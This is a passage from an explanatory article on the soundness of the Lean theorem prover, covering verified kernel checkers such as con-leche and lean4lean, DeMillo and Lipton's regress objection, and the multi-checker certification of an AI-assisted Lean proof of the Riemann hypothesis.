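The kernel automatically replaces the left side of the equation with the right for a built-in type, but for a rebuilt type the equation may only be a theorem, which a proof has to cite each time it needs the replacement. Existing Lean proofs rely on automatic replacement everywhere, so a kernel without built-in data types could not check Mathlib without changes to its proofs. Breitner wanted to translate Lean into a logic with only one kind of equality, where a proof of a = b allows a to be replaced with b anywhere. In the meantime, the tool can help people writing verified checkers by reducing the number of constructions they have to justify.

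### The case for a verified checker

Breitner calls verified checkers "the real fix" for the summer's bugs, but his first attempt was closer to Paulson's design. On 30 July, the day Paulson's post appeared, Breitner asked Claude to build a version of nanoda with a small proof system for set theory inside it. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, it would have to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. When it assigned a type to an expression, it would have to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set.

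Such a checker need not be correct in general, because it justifies each step as it goes. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs and repeated tests made it too slow to be practical. con-leche, which came out of the same effort, instead has a single proof about the whole program, so it does not repeat this work each time it runs.

A verified checker can still refuse valid proofs. The theorem about con-leche covers only what it accepts, and the version bundled with Lean 4.36.0 could not process the Riemann hypothesis proof because it did not support one of the proof's data types. Nobody could mistake this failure for an acceptance, but a user with only that version could not have used it to check the proof.

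Carneiro's work on lean4lean shows why it is worth having a computer check the theory as well. An earlier proof of his about Lean's type theory included unique typing, the property that if an expression has two types, the two are equal. To prove it, he sorted typing arguments into levels. He needed the result of substituting an expression of level j into one of level i to have a level no higher than the larger of i and j, but the method guarantees only a limit of i + j. While formalising the theory, Carneiro reported that the argument fails and demoted unique typing to a conjecture. He could still prove Lean's consistency without unique typing, but a proof that lean4lean is correct needs the property in some form.

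In October de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months. By December, according to Breitner, there were rumours that an AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it. The proof would be valuable even with con-leche available, because lean4lean follows the official kernel's code closely and a proof about it could expose errors in both.

Verification also addresses doubts about Lean's logic, which no amount of testing can settle. Werner showed in 1997 how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's and back (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The translation back needs extra axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, made the connection more precise by proving that a statement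 about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers is provable in Lean's theory exactly when it is provable in standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. For such statements, anyone who trusts that set theory has no further reason to worry about Lean's rules, though the result does not cover the program that implements them.

### The regress objection

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026), DeMillo and Lipton argued that none of this settles the matter. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had written a well-known attack on program verification, arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now apply the argument to AI-written proofs in Lean. To trust such a proof, they write, one must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath, and a program that checks the checker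 is only one more thing to trust.

DeMillo and Lipton's best support is a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to establish that it is safe, because a corrupted compiler can insert a fault that the source does not contain. This problem affects con-leche's consistency proof, which covers the algorithm and not the compiled program. DeMillo and Lipton are also right to object to the claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", since Lean's developers repaired eight threats to soundness in a month.

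Other parts of the argument are weaker. DeMillo and Lipton say that readers must also trust the AI model's reasoning, but the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. They take OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers in October as a sign that the automated process is fragile. As Xena points out, the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code, so the episode is a better argument for checking papers in Lean than against it. DeMillo and Lipton also attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots", although the postmortem traced it to two unrelated bugs.

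They are careless with sources too. They credit Terence Tao with describing a "summer of Lean soundness bugs", but the text they cite is a guest post by Hales on Tao's blog. They also date Paulson's post to June 2026, a month before the false disproof it discusses.

The most convincing reply to Thompson's problem is to use programs built with different compilers, such as con-leche and its Rust translation, con-ron. This makes an undetected error less likely but not impossible, since both may run on the same faulty hardware. Relying on human readers doesn't solve the problem either, since they can share a mistaken belief or trust a referee who missed an error. DeMillo and Lipton open by quoting the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that we know nothing for certain, which applies to their preferred method as much as to Lean.

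Some warn that a false lemma in a core library could support any number of false results, and that most flaws will go undetected because there are too many proofs for people to read. The first point is correct, but people don't need to read the proofs for flaws to be found, because a repaired checker can recheck the library. The warning therefore applies mainly to wrong definitions and to bugs that remain in every checker in use.

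### The Riemann hypothesis proof as a test

Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It was a severe test: 17 million lines, written with AI, about the most famous open problem in mathematics, four months after the false Collatz disproof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day and published a log as the results came in:

| Check | Result on 20 November | Finished (UTC) |
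|---|---|---|
| Build of all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Replay with the official kernel, file by file | Accepts | About 18:17 |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepts | 19:05 |
| con-leche, newest version, on the exported proof | Accepts | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison of the theorems with trusted statements | All five match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepts | About 21:55 |
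| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined, unsupported data type | No verdict |
| Official kernel on the exported proof | Still running at 22:05 | No verdict |
| Full Comparator run | Still running at 22:05 | No verdict |

con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. lean4lean at first gave up on five files with long calculations, and accepted them once Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. He published the exported proof with checksums, so other people could repeat the main checks without building anything. The download is 7.7 GB and unpacks to 61.6 GB, which gives some idea of the burden that Paulson complains about. But a reader with about 50 GB of memory can run con-leche on it.

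The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build had finished. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the proof, and Comparator had confirmed the statement. The version of con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 had declined the proof, so somebody must have used a newer one.

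The certification used four criteria that Xena had published on 12 November, eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could have chosen them to suit the proof. The formal statement must be the intended one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

The first criterion was unusually easy to meet because the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed its definition. By contrast, Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions outside Mathlib, and running more kernels would not speed up the work of checking them. In mid-November Xena had not encountered anyone who claimed to have checked the proof's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

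Claude helped to produce the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. Claude's repeated involvement would be a reasonable worry if con-leche had been the only checker, but nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel all existed by 2024, and people all over the world repeated the build.

The reported numbers of declarations differ. con-leche accepted 1,468,418, while a run of nanoda by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein covered 1,484,729, according to Schiller, whose own map of the theorem's dependencies has 1,478,219. Programs can count declarations differently, for instance by including or omitting those that Lean generates for each data type. Nobody has published a reconciliation of the counts, which would show whether either checker skipped anything.

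The proof could be certified without waiting for confidence in Lean to recover. A theorem can be trusted as long as no bug let its proof through every checker. Lean probably still has undiscovered bugs, but that does not cast doubt on a proof that several different kernels accept, including one with a proof of consistency. Alpöge used Lean 4.33.1, which had a known flaw, the string-slicing error that Trail of Bits had reported. This flaw did not affect the proof because the error requires compiled evaluation, and the axiom audit shows that the proof uses none.

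Schiller's independent build started at 01:17 UTC on 21 November and finished on the 23rd, nearly 40 hours after the certification. It confirmed that an outsider could compile the published source with a downloaded copy of Mathlib and get the same theorem with the same three axioms. Schiller also wrote out the Riemann hypothesis in full under a new name and proved it from Alpöge's theorem, which rules out a trick that depends on the name. For checks with other kernels, Schiller relied on the joint certification of 21 November and on Rubinstein's results.

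The audit's main purpose was to answer J. L. Nielsen, who argued that the proof was empty because parts of it were trivial. Besides the condition defined as `True`, Nielsen objected to a quantity called a height, which the proof defines by a formula chosen to make a comparison work. In his view, the kernel had "checked how the term was assembled, not that the argument holds". Schiller replied that in a formal proof these are the same thing, and gave a short example of a valid argument with a made-to-order quantity:

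```
Define H = (x² + y²)/2.
Since (x − y)² ≥ 0, we have xy ≤ H.
Therefore 2xy ≤ x² + y².
```

H has no independent meaning, and somebody chose it only because it fits between the two sides. The inequality is still true, because the step from (x − y)² ≥ 0 to xy ≤ H is valid. Mathematicians routinely choose intermediate quantities this way.

Nielsen was right that names such as `anyGeometry` suggest more geometry than the definitions contain. Schiller could not find the central argument and described the proof as accepted by the kernel but "not understood". DeMillo and Lipton's complaint holds on this point, since mathematicians will need much longer to learn why the theorem is true than the day the checkers took to establish that it is.
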